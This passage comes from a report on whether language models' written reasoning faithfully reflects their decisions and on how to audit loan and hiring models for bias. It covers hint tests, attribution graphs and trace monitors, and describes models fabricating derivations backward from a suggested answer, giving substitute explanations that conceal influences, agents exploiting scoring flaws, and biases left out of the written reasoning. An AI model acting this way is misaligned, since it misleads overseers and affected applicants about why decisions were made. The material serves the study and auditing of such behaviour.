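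Instructions did not reliably fix the problem. Telling the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the difference in silent adoption between the user's message and the tool for seven of the 15. For Qwen 3.5, the difference narrowed mostly because silent adoption rose for information in the user's message. Warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 percentage points. If a branch manager's email in the loan file calls the applicant difficult, the lender cannot count on an instruction to make the trace show whether the email affected the decision.

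### Comparing the words with internal activity

A hint test compares a trace with the model's behaviour, whereas *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model wrote with the activity inside its network. The paper studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, using attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the internal steps that led to a particular word of output. To draw one, the researchers train a second model to imitate the first using components that often stand for a recognisable concept, such as "Texas" or "ends in 5". The graph shows which of these components activated which others. Because the graph describes the second model, the researchers test it by suppressing the corresponding activity in the original model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

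In one test, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, though it cannot calculate that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 times 0.8 was 4, which reads like an independent check, but the graph showed that it got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, the model changed its working to arrive at the new one.

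The same model gave a faithful account of its work on an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64. It found the square root of 64, which matched its written explanation, and a wrong suggestion from the user did not change the result. The calculation it had described unfaithfully was one it couldn't do.

Lindsey and colleagues also found a medical example in which the model's written explanation roughly matched its internal activity. The model read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, and recommended asking about visual disturbances. It explained that the symptoms suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Components that represent pre-eclampsia were active before the model wrote the word. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead recommended a question that fitted a gallbladder disorder.

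These examples were selected from the method's successes. The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured only a small part of the computation. It also could not explain why the model used the suggested answer at all. The examples show that a model can produce a plausible derivation by working backwards from its conclusion, but not how often this happens.

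In the loan case, a model that had picked up a recommendation to refuse might choose whichever income figure puts the debt ratio above the limit. The arithmetic in the trace would be correct, but a clerk could catch the problem by checking the income figure against the payslip and the lender's policy, without knowing anything about the network.

### Asking the model afterwards

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the sum of 36 and 59. It answered 95, and the graph showed two routes running in parallel. One estimated the size of the result by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other found the last digit, 5, from a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in school.

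The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from text in which people describe it, but learned to add through a separate effect of its training, so nothing forced its description to match its method. The same could be true of a model's account of why it refused a loan, since its training text contains many standard reasons for refusing credit.

The model that added 36 and 59 had written no reasoning that it could have consulted. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models report an influence that is written in their own trace. The researchers asked three open-weight models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models nearly always included, such as Einstein among the scientists. The researchers then inserted a sentence at the start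 of the trace, worded as if the model had written it, telling the model to leave that item out. Some of these sentences gave an extreme reason, such as hatred of humans, and others gave a plausible one, such as pseudoscientific groups having co-opted Einstein's name.

The inserted sentences reduced the share of lists containing the expected item from more than 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason. This is good evidence that a trace can shape the answer that follows it. The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing and counted the replies that gave the inserted reason as the model's own.

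| Model | Disclosed an extreme reason | Disclosed a plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

The other replies typically gave a respectable reason instead, such as a wish to cover a range of fields. The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low, because the researchers asked the question in all 30,000 cases with an inserted sentence, apparently including those where the model had listed the item and had no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 listed the item in 44% of the cases with a plausible reason, and excluding these would raise its disclosure rate to about 63%. For extreme reasons, the same correction gives only about 7%.

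Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the influence, and report that internal signals associated with deception and flattery were strongly active while the models wrote their substitute explanations. This correlation does not establish that the models intended to deceive. For an administrator, though, it matters little whether a false account is a lie or a stock phrase. If the office manager asks the system why it refused the loan, the reply may suggest something to check, but she should not give it to a court as the reason. The models also disclosed least often the reasons that an organisation would most need to know about.

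### Omission and unfaithfulness

The main objection to hint tests is that they treat an incomplete account as a false one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a short text has to leave out most of the computation behind an answer, so a trace may omit the hint and still describe other factors that contributed. Zaman and Srivastava add that a trace can pass a hint test by mentioning a hint that had little to do with the decision.

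A standard hint test on three small open-weight models labelled at least 80% of the traces unfaithful. Two other tests were then applied to those traces. The first replaces the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changes, the trace was contributing something. By this test, up to 60% of the traces that had failed the hint test counted as faithful, depending on the model and the hint. The second test makes the model unlearn a single reasoning step and checks for the same change. For one of the models, at least half of the failed traces that this test could assess contained a step that affected the answer.

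The two tests also often disagreed with each other. Gemma-3-4b did well on the first and badly on the second, while Llama-3.2-3B got higher scores on the second. A score from any one of these tests measures only part of what "faithfulness" means.

Zaman and Srivastava also examined whether models leave out the hint merely because each trace has limited room. They generated 128 traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. If n traces led to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the chance is:

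1 − (number of ways to choose k traces from the n − c that don't mention it) ÷ (number of ways to choose k from all n)

If 2 of 10 traces mention the hint, one trace picked at random has a 20% chance of revealing it, and five together have a 78% chance. In the experiment, when the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 traces for Gemma-3-4b but stayed below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was in metadata or in black squares marking an option, more traces made almost no difference for the small models.

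The manager has only one trace for the contested decision, and it may omit an influence that other runs mention. But if she can see raw traces, the result gives her an easy way to look for influences. She can rerun the file 16 times, read all the traces, and test anything suspicious by removing it from the file. Even if no trace mentions an influence, she can't rule it out.

### Mediation analysis

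In one experiment, Zaman and Srivastava examined how a hint changes a model's answer when the reasoning trace never mentions the hint. The model may settle on the hinted answer and then write a justification that has no effect on it, or the hint may change the reasoning in the trace, which then changes the answer. They used causal mediation analysis to estimate how much of the hint's influence takes each route.

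The researchers combined questions and traces from different runs and measured the probability that the model gave to the hinted answer. This example uses invented probabilities:

| Question shown | Trace supplied | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 40% |
| Without the hint | Written under the hint, without mentioning it | 35% |

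The direct effect is the change from adding the hint while keeping the original trace, here 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. The indirect effect is the change from swapping in the trace written with the hint while leaving the hint out, here 35 − 10 = 25 points. The researchers average both effects over many questions.

For the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically distinguishable from zero on all three small models and all three sets of questions. The traces therefore carried some of the hint's influence without mentioning its source. The stronger route depended on the model and the hint. The direct route was generally stronger when metadata gave the answer away, and the indirect route when black squares marked it. Two larger models also showed indirect effects in several settings. For one of them, Qwen-3-32B, the trace sometimes worked against a hint in the metadata.

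Suppose a clerk's note leads the model to describe an applicant's debts more harshly, and the harsher description leads it to refuse her application. The argument about debt is then a real cause of the refusal, and would push the model towards refusing even if someone deleted the note and left the argument in place. But the applicant would read only about her debts, not about the note, which may be the easiest thing to challenge. The mediation analysis is strong evidence against dismissing such traces as causally irrelevant, but they can still be incomplete, and Barez and colleagues require completeness as well as causal relevance.

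The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that omitting a hint does not prove a trace unfaithful, not that all traces are faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous when people rely on the trace. An incomplete trace can still give a lender leads to investigate, but in a discrimination case the omitted factor may be the only one that matters.

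The study's automated judge of whether a trace mentioned the hint was inaccurate. Only 36% of the traces it flagged did mention the hint, and it found only 31% of those that did. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots test and the unlearning test on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held. The results from repeated sampling are less certain, because the judge will produce more false positives as the number of traces grows. But false positives alone would not easily explain why the rate rose for one kind of hint and stayed flat for others.

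### Measuring the measures

A faithfulness score also depends on which answers the researchers include. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, examined studies that score only the traces behind correct answers. They gave models arithmetic problems made of linked steps, changed a step, and checked whether the answer changed as it should. A program calculated the correct answer to each altered problem, so they could score every case, even when the model's original answer was wrong.

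Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems and responds properly to the change in 60 of those 80 and in 5 of the other 20. Its score is 65% on all problems and 75% on the ones it solved. Pan and Pan proved that the difference between these two scores always equals Cov(A, C) ÷ P(C = 1). A is 1 if the answer responds properly and 0 if not, and C is 1 if the original answer was correct and 0 if not. Their covariance, Cov(A, C), is positive when the two tend to occur together, and P(C = 1) is the share of original answers that were correct. In the example, the difference is (0.60 − 0.65 × 0.80) ÷ 0.80, or 0.10.

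Counting only correct answers raised GLM-5.3's score by 7.4 percentage points on 1,000 problems. The difference was positive in all four setups tested. Part of it was associated with problem length, since longer problems tended to produce both more wrong answers and fewer proper responses. A lender that checks traces only for decisions it believes were right could overestimate the traces' quality in the same way, even though the wrong decisions are the ones people contest.

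To check a faithfulness measure properly, researchers need cases where they already know what determined the model's answer. Pan and Pan describe a 2026 benchmark by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, called Bona Fide, that builds such cases in two ways. In some, the model gives the correct answer outright. In others, it follows a wrong hint, which strongly suggests that the hint determined the answer. Researchers can use these cases to identify a bad measure, but the cases are much simpler than a loan file in which several facts support the same decision.

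### Tasks that need written reasoning

In most hint tests, a model can settle on an answer to the question without writing out its reasoning. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that traces deserve more trust on harder tasks. As Li and colleagues summarise the argument, the trace on those tasks is part of the computation rather than a rationalisation. A monitor that reads the trace may then see steps that the answer depends on.

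The argument applies to misconduct that takes planning. An agent that manipulates a complicated test may have to work out how, and Baker and colleagues (cited by Barez and colleagues) found that traces can reveal agents exploiting flaws in how their developers score them. The argument is less reassuring about simple bias. A model can react badly to one sentence about an applicant's religion without writing out any steps, even if the rest of the file requires a long calculation.

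A model's answer can also depend on a written step for one question but not for the next. Barez and colleagues describe researchers deleting the line "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144, after which the model still answered 12. They suggest estimating how far the answer depends on the trace for each type of task. A lender that can edit raw traces could get a rough estimate by changing the stated debt ratio in a few hundred of them and counting how many decisions change. But some decisions might change only because the edited trace is unlike anything the model would write.

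Models can also sometimes keep relevant reasoning out of the trace, so a clean trace is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

### Traces as evidence for a monitor

Emmons and colleagues consider monitorability more important than faithfulness for overseeing a running system. Li and colleagues note that some researchers use faithfulness as a stand-in for monitorability, while others, including Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, measure the monitors directly.

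Gema and colleagues also tested this directly, using two OpenAI models as monitors. Both did worse where silent adoption was more common. Seeing the trace measurably helped the more advanced monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, when the preference came in the user's message, but not when it came through a tool. The older GPT-4o-mini benefited in both cases. The value of a trace therefore depends partly on which monitor reads it, so a lender should test its own monitor on the kind of files it handles.

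In the exam-question study by Li and colleagues, the false claim that an expert had endorsed a wrong answer led the model to choose that answer on 112 of 398 questions, and 73% of the traces the researchers examined mentioned the claim. The monitor with the perfect score had also seen the correct answers, so it did not need the trace. Nobody has an answer key for a loan application, so we can infer little from this result about how well the monitor would do in real use.

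The researchers tried to find where in the network the claim took effect. They copied internal activity from a run without the claim into a run with it, one location at a time, and checked whether this restored the correct answer. They found no such place, perhaps because the effect is spread across the network or because the method is too crude. A mention of the expert therefore shows that the model wrote about the claim, but not that the claim affected the model in the way the trace describes.

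In the study of security flaws, the panel of language models that graded the analyses saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, but it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. One analysis claimed that hidden null characters would make a program reserve too little memory, causing an overflow. The panel accepted this analysis unanimously, while two human reviewers rejected it. The overflow could not happen, because the functions involved all stop at the same null character.

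The panel had enough information to do better. A human expert given the same material agreed moderately well with the earlier human grades, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The panel scored about 0.15 against either person. When the researchers required it to quote code for every condition of a flaw, it went to the other extreme and marked almost no analysis as correct. Li and colleagues expect newer models to make better monitors. Until a lender has tested a monitor on files with known errors, it has no more reason to trust the monitor than the software that wrote the traces.

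## Testing for bias when the stated reasoning does not mention it

A monitor that reads reasoning traces can find only the biases stated in them. The office manager can also test whether religion affects her system's loan decisions by changing the religion listed in the files, running them again and comparing the results. She can do this even if the vendor shows her no reasoning, although traces can help her choose what to test. The table compares four methods.

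| Method | What the lender needs | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rates by group | Past decisions and each applicant's group | Whether groups get different results in real use | Why the results differ |
| Paired-input test | Permission to run the system many times | Whether changing one attribute changes decisions | Attributes that nobody varied |
| Reading traces | Raw traces, or at least summaries | Influences the model wrote about | Influences it left out |
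| Measuring internal activity | An open-weight model and research skills | Whether the network represents groups differently | Whether the difference affects any decision |

### Outcome rates and the impact ratio

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose a lender approves 120 of 200 applicants from the majority religion (60%) and 24 of 50 from a minority religion (48%). The impact ratio for the minority is 48 ÷ 60, or 0.8. New York City's audit law uses this ratio for hiring tools. The ratio measures outcomes for real applicants, and the manager can calculate it from ordinary records if she knows the applicants' religions.

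A ratio of 0.8 doesn't show that the system used religion, because a system that ignored religion could produce the same ratio if the minority applicants in this example had higher debts. A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee fairness either. A model might approve ten women it would have refused if they were men, and refuse ten others it would have approved if they were men. Sex would then have decided 20 cases without changing the approval rates.

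Outcome rates and paired tests sometimes disagree. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on predicting people's income, reoffending and credit card defaults. The models judged two versions of each record, which differed only in sex or race, with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised the share of pairs with conflicting answers from 1.7% to 8.6%. But the gap between the groups' overall outcome rates widened in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, narrowed in four and barely moved in one. When QwQ-32B predicted income, reasoning shrank the gap between men and women by 1.8 percentage points but raised the share of conflicting pairs from 3.2% to 9.0%. An auditor who saw only the outcome rates would have concluded that reasoning made the model fairer.

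Some of the new conflicts may reflect instability rather than a response to sex or race, since any small change of wording can alter the reasoning in a long trace. A tester can estimate how many by also changing an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, and counting how often the decision flips.

### Paired-input tests and McNemar's test

Economists have long tested employers for bias by sending them pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the name. Testing an automated system this way takes far less time and effort, because a tester can submit thousands of pairs in a day and no employer has to read them.

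In this example with invented counts, a tester runs 2,500 loan applications twice, once with a minority religion in the file and once with the majority religion. The decisions match in 2,143 pairs. In 225 pairs the model approves only the minority version, and in 132 it approves only the majority version. The approval rate is therefore higher for the minority version by (225 − 132) ÷ 2,500, or 3.7 percentage points.

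McNemar's test measures how surprising such a split would be if religion made no difference. It ignores the matching pairs. The 357 flips should then fall about evenly, with roughly 178 each way. If b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction, the test statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (225 − 132)² ÷ (225 + 132) = 8,649 ÷ 357 ≈ 24.2

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in 5% of tests, and a value as high as 24.2 about once in a million. The result depends heavily on the number of pairs. With 100 pairs and flips in roughly the same proportions, 9 against 5, the statistic would be only 1.1, and the tester could not draw any conclusion.

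In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of job candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, invited only the candidate with a distinctively White name in 953 pairs and only the one with a distinctively Black name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The paper uses a slightly stricter formula, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, but this still gives a statistic of about 186.

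### Biases missing from the reasoning

Arcuschin and colleagues, whose loan experiment included the two applications that differed in a sentence about religion, combined paired tests with a check of the traces. They count a factor as an unmentioned bias if it shifts decisions in one direction by a statistically significant amount on McNemar's test and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped. Religion met both conditions for Claude Sonnet 4, with a shift of 3.7 points and a citation rate of 12.4%. "Bias" here means any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

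Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. For each task, a language model read 30 sample files and proposed factors that might sway a biased person. Another model then wrote two versions of each file for every factor. Someone who tests 100 factors at the usual 5% threshold should expect about five false alarms, so the researchers divided that threshold by the number of factors.

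Every unmentioned gender bias found in the tests favoured women, and every unmentioned racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. The tests also revealed biases that few auditors would have thought to look for. For example, two of Google's Gemma models approved loans 3 to 4 percentage points more often when the applicant wrote formally, even though the finances were the same.

In one pair of loan applications that differed only in the applicant's stated race, Claude Sonnet 4 gave neutral-sounding reasons for opposite decisions. The applicant was a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model rejected him, citing possible fraud and an income implausible for a janitor. When it described him as African American, the model treated the same income as a strength and approved the loan. A reviewer who saw only one of these explanations would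 find it acceptable.

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants without mentioning this in its reasoning. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases. It missed the other six because the software that checked the traces misclassified related words as a mention of the bias.

The models cited most of the factors the researchers tested. The researchers' breakdown for six of the models lists 152 factors per model in the loan task, or 912 combinations of model and factor. In 773 of these (85%), the model cited the factor in more than 30% of the responses checked, and only 17 combinations were unmentioned biases. The researchers also report that one model cited 104 of the 107 factors that significantly changed its loan decisions. That figure is probably too high, because the equivalent count for a closely related model, 96 of 99,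 seems to include 25 factors that the breakdown lists as having no significant effect.

How often a model cites a factor can vary greatly between tasks. In hiring, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of its responses. In loan decisions, it raised Gemma 3 12B's approvals by 3.5 points, and the model cited it in 1% of the flipped pairs. An administrator who finds a system's reasoning traces informative in one department can't assume they will be informative in another.

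### Realistic job details and neutral reasons

Simple paired tests can make a model look fairer than it is. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took 111 real résumés of IT workers and changed only the name, to signal race and gender. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. Under these conditions, the differences between groups were close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

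The researchers then added details a real employer would supply, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some versions they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points. Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 points to 11. Every difference favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

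The effect was hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given a description of Meta and answered only yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the gap, but adding the top-10% rule brought it back. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity was the cause, but the gap stayed about the same size when they deleted that language.

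Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender in any response. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing only the name flipped the decision for 63 résumés, and the reasoning never mentioned the name's influence. Since Anthropic normally releases only summaries of this model's reasoning, the researchers may not have seen the raw reasoning.

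### Silence on hard tasks

Karvonen and Marks suggest that traces reveal little in résumé screening because a model can easily justify either answer. The trace might reveal more on harder tasks, where the model has to write out its reasoning to succeed. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on difficult medical diagnoses. It singled out cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without a trace, so the model could not have decided first and justified the answer afterwards.

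Researchers ran each case many times with an attribute, such as the patient's sex, in the file and many times without it. Suppose the model gives the right diagnosis in 50% of runs that include the patient's sex and in 40% of runs that don't. Then at least (50 − 40) ÷ 50, or 20%, of the right answers in the first group depended on that information. The true share could be higher, because the patient's sex may also have influenced answers that the model could have reached without it.

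By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that needed a trace, and the traces almost never mentioned it. A patient's sex can be proper medical evidence, so this is not a finding of discrimination. But a reviewer who relied on the traces would have missed this influence.

Bürger and colleagues explain how a trace can be necessary and still omit an influence. A model may need to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, but take the patient's age into account in a single internal step that needs no words. They expect traces to become reliable when handling an attribute such as age takes many consecutive steps, but they have not tested this.

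### Neutralising race and gender inside a model

Instructions not to discriminate had failed in the realistic tests, so Karvonen and Marks changed the internal activity of four open-weight models instead. They did it in four steps:

1. They ran each model on short invented scenarios about people of different races and genders, and recorded the average activity for each group at every layer of the network.
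2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's. After some rescaling, the result is a direction, meaning a pattern of activity along which the two groups differ.
3. They found the midpoint between the two groups' averages along that direction.
4. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activity to the midpoint along that direction and left everything else alone.

The last step follows the formula v′ = v − (v·u − b)u, where v is the model's activity, u is the direction, v·u is how far the activity lies along it, and b is the midpoint. Suppose v·u averages 3 for scenarios about White people and 1 for those about Black people, so b is 2. A résumé with a value of 2.8 moves down by 0.8. Every résumé ends up at 2, so the model can no longer use this signal to tell candidates apart.

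The remaining differences in interview rates were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Since the directions came from invented scenarios and still worked on real résumés, the method is probably not tied to one kind of prompt. It modestly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points depending on the model, and changed average acceptance rates in settings without bias by at most 1.8 points.

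A lender can edit a model this way only if the model is open-weight and its staff know how to make the edit. It also has to decide in advance which attributes to neutralise. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with White candidates and men with women, and most of their prompts lacked a detailed job description. Their evidence that the edit worked came from paired tests, so a lender that edits its model still has to run them.

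Internal measurements can also reveal differences that the decisions don't. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) used sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" and their opposites to find a direction for expertise in a model's internal activity, then scored how far the activity lay along it. Pushing Gemma-2-2B towards expertise raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing it away lowered the rate to 24.8%. On résumés that differed only in the name, the scores varied by race and gender, but the hiring rates did not differ significantly.

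An internal difference is a good reason to repeat the paired tests whenever the prompt changes, even if it has not changed any decisions so far. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested also looked fair until the prompt named an employer. However, an internal difference does not harm applicants unless it changes a decision, and the score is not always easy to interpret. In Llama-3-8B, for example, rejected candidates often scored higher than accepted ones.

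### Why studies find different biases

One reason is the age of the models. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model in Gao and colleagues' study that favoured White names. The other 13, all from 2024 or later, either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names by up to 3 points. OpenAI's models went from favouring White names in 2023 to favouring Black names in 2024, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no clear gap.

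Training appears to explain much of this. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions and human preferences selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In earlier experiments, human employers gave Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses and disabled candidates 41% fewer.

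Wang and colleagues also compared ten models before and after that training. The training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates two and a half times as large. A possible reason is that the training data contains few examples that advocate equality for disabled people. In the safety data for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data, such examples were 34% rarer than those for gender and 40% rarer than those for race. This is a correlation in one family of models, so it does not prove the cause.

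The direction of bias can also depend on the question. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models from 2023 and 2024 whether to hire a candidate, how qualified the candidate was, and what to pay. The models generally favored women on hiring and qualifications, but most recommended lower pay for them. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that gendered wording in the job description may matter too.

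*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) gives a more cautious picture. In the study, five current models rated, decided on or ranked job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the rankings, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 of a place, which was comparable to or larger than any demographic effect.

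This result conflicts with Wang and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Wang's candidate profiles stated race, gender and disability outright, while Vohra and Ravikiran signalled race and gender only through names, which a model may barely detect. They also used only 12 basic profiles for each task and mostly switched reasoning off. Their results rule out a ranking penalty as large as an earlier study had reported, but only for hiring.

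Their study also shows why the manager should not ask a model to compare identical applications under different names. When models ranked four such applications, they declared a tie every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show whether race affects the models' decisions. In most cases the models also recognised the exercise as a test of fairness. The manager can avoid this problem by submitting each version in a separate request, so that the model never sees two versions of the same application.

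A published audit is therefore a poor guide to a particular lender's system, even if it covers the same model. The manager needs to test with her own instructions, files and answer format, and test again after the vendor changes the model.

### Proxies and factors nobody tested

A proxy is information that stands in for other information, as a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an internal recruiting tool at Amazon that learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". A paired test that changed only the candidate's name could have missed this, because a line about, for example, a women's football team would have appeared in both versions of the résumé.

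Karvonen and Marks tested whether models infer race from a proxy by removing candidates' names and adding membership of a college's alumni network. Some models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Neutralising the race direction, which the researchers had found without using any college names, greatly reduced the gap. This is fairly good evidence that the models were inferring race and not just responding to differences in the colleges' prestige.

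The loan manager has the same problem if an applicant's bank statement lists donations to a mosque. If she changes the stated religion but leaves the donations in, both versions still suggest that the applicant is Muslim, and the model may treat them alike. She should change all the linked signals together, then change them one at a time if the decision flips. She can also check outcome rates. If minority applicants do worse than others with similar incomes and debts, but the paired test finds nothing, she should suspect that she missed a proxy.

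Automation lets testers check more factors, but it can still miss some. The method of Arcuschin and colleagues tests only the factors that a language model proposes, plus any that a lender adds. Rewriting a file to vary one factor can also change other details, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors for this reason.

Small lenders are also limited by how few past applications they have. If a fifth of pairs flip, a test with 200 pairs can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more, and correcting for testing several factors would raise that threshold. Such a test would probably not detect the 3.7-point shift for religion. Small lenders can generate synthetic applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, but these may not resemble those of their real customers.

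### From a pattern to one applicant

A pattern across thousands of files is weak evidence about one applicant's refusal. Even a flipped pair doesn't prove much, since two runs of the same file can produce different decisions. In the invented McNemar example, if chance flips fell equally in both directions and religion never hurt a minority applicant, about 132 of the 225 flips in the minority's favour would be due to chance and the other 93 to religion.

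The manager can get better evidence by running the applicant's own file many times. Suppose the model refuses it in 70 of 100 runs with the applicant's religion included and in 40 of 100 runs without it. The calculation that Bürger and colleagues used for diagnoses would then show that at least (70 − 40) ÷ 70, or 43%, of the refusals with religion included depended on it. If the figures were 98 and 2, the minimum would be 98%, and few courts would need more evidence. Bürger and colleagues stress that such experiments can't determine whether the attribute influenced any single response. Unless the results are that lopsided, the manager can only estimate how likely it is that religion affected the original refusal.

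This test does not use the trace. A discrimination claim may not need certainty anyway. Under the British rule that shifts the burden of proof, a large difference in the test results for the applicant's own file might be enough to make the lender show that religion had no influence.

### What traces add

Bias sometimes appears openly in a model's stated reasoning. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, had six models continue short stories, such as one about a Muslim man who walks into a shop with a backpack. Of the traces that led to a stereotyped ending, 34.2% contained an open appeal to a supposed statistic about the group. Anyone reading those traces would have noticed the bias without needing a second version of the story, but the other two-thirds contained no such appeal. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) found something similar in 257 traces on gender, where openly biased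 statements were only one of several behaviours that accompanied biased answers.

Reading traces also produces false alarms. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Searching traces for mentions of the factor would therefore flag many files where it did not affect the decision.

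Software may be able to use weaker signals than an explicit statement. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, trained a model to score reasoning for fairness. Their system generates several reasoning traces for each case and gives low-scoring traces less weight in the decision. This made reoffending predictions and social media moderation fairer without reducing accuracy. Some traces must therefore contain usable information about bias, although a lender that receives only summaries may not be able to use it.

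Traces are most useful to the manager as a source of things to test. Suppose the traces for refused minority applicants repeatedly mention "irregular transfers", and the transfers turn out to be donations to mosques. The traces never mention religion, and a paired test of stated religion might find nothing. She can remove the transfers from the files, run the files again and count how many refusals become approvals.

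## Experiments on people who receive explanations

Somebody reading the traces has to notice the phrase "irregular transfers" before the manager can test whether it stands in for religion. How people respond to an explanation is a separate question from how accurate it is. Researchers have measured whether an explanation makes a decision feel fair, which matters most to applicants, and whether it helps a reviewer, such as the banker who signs off a loan, catch a wrong decision. An explanation can make a decision feel fair without helping the reviewer catch a mistake. When the agent in the loan case counted a car payment twice, a polite letter citing a debt ratio of 45% might have satisfied both the applicant and the banker, although the lender's policy allowed the loan.

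### Perceived fairness

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* that people see judging by machines as less fair than judging by humans. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested whether giving reasons narrows the difference. They recruited 4,250 members of a German online panel, representative of the population by age, gender and education. Each participant read about three public decisions, on an asylum seeker's request to move nearer his sister, a mother's application for a bilingual daycare place, and a student's application for a master's programme. Some participants read letters signed by an official, and others read letters describing the decision as fully automated. All participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the treatment on 7-point scales, and the researchers averaged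 the two.

Each letter gave one of four kinds of reason or none. The table uses the daycare letter as its example, but the figures cover all three decisions.

| What the letter added to the refusal | Rise in fairness rating, automated decision | Rise in fairness rating, human decision |
|---|---|---|
| The decision followed the applicable regulations | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| The general criteria, such as the capacity of the chosen centres | 0.48 | 0.34 |
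| The criteria, and that the mother could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| The criteria, and that the chosen centres had no free place | 1.22 | 0.82 |

Reasons about the individual case raised fairness ratings more for automated decisions than for human ones, which narrowed the gap between the two from nearly 0.6 points to about 0.2. The reference to "applicable regulations" also raised the ratings, even though an agency could include it in any letter without looking at the file.

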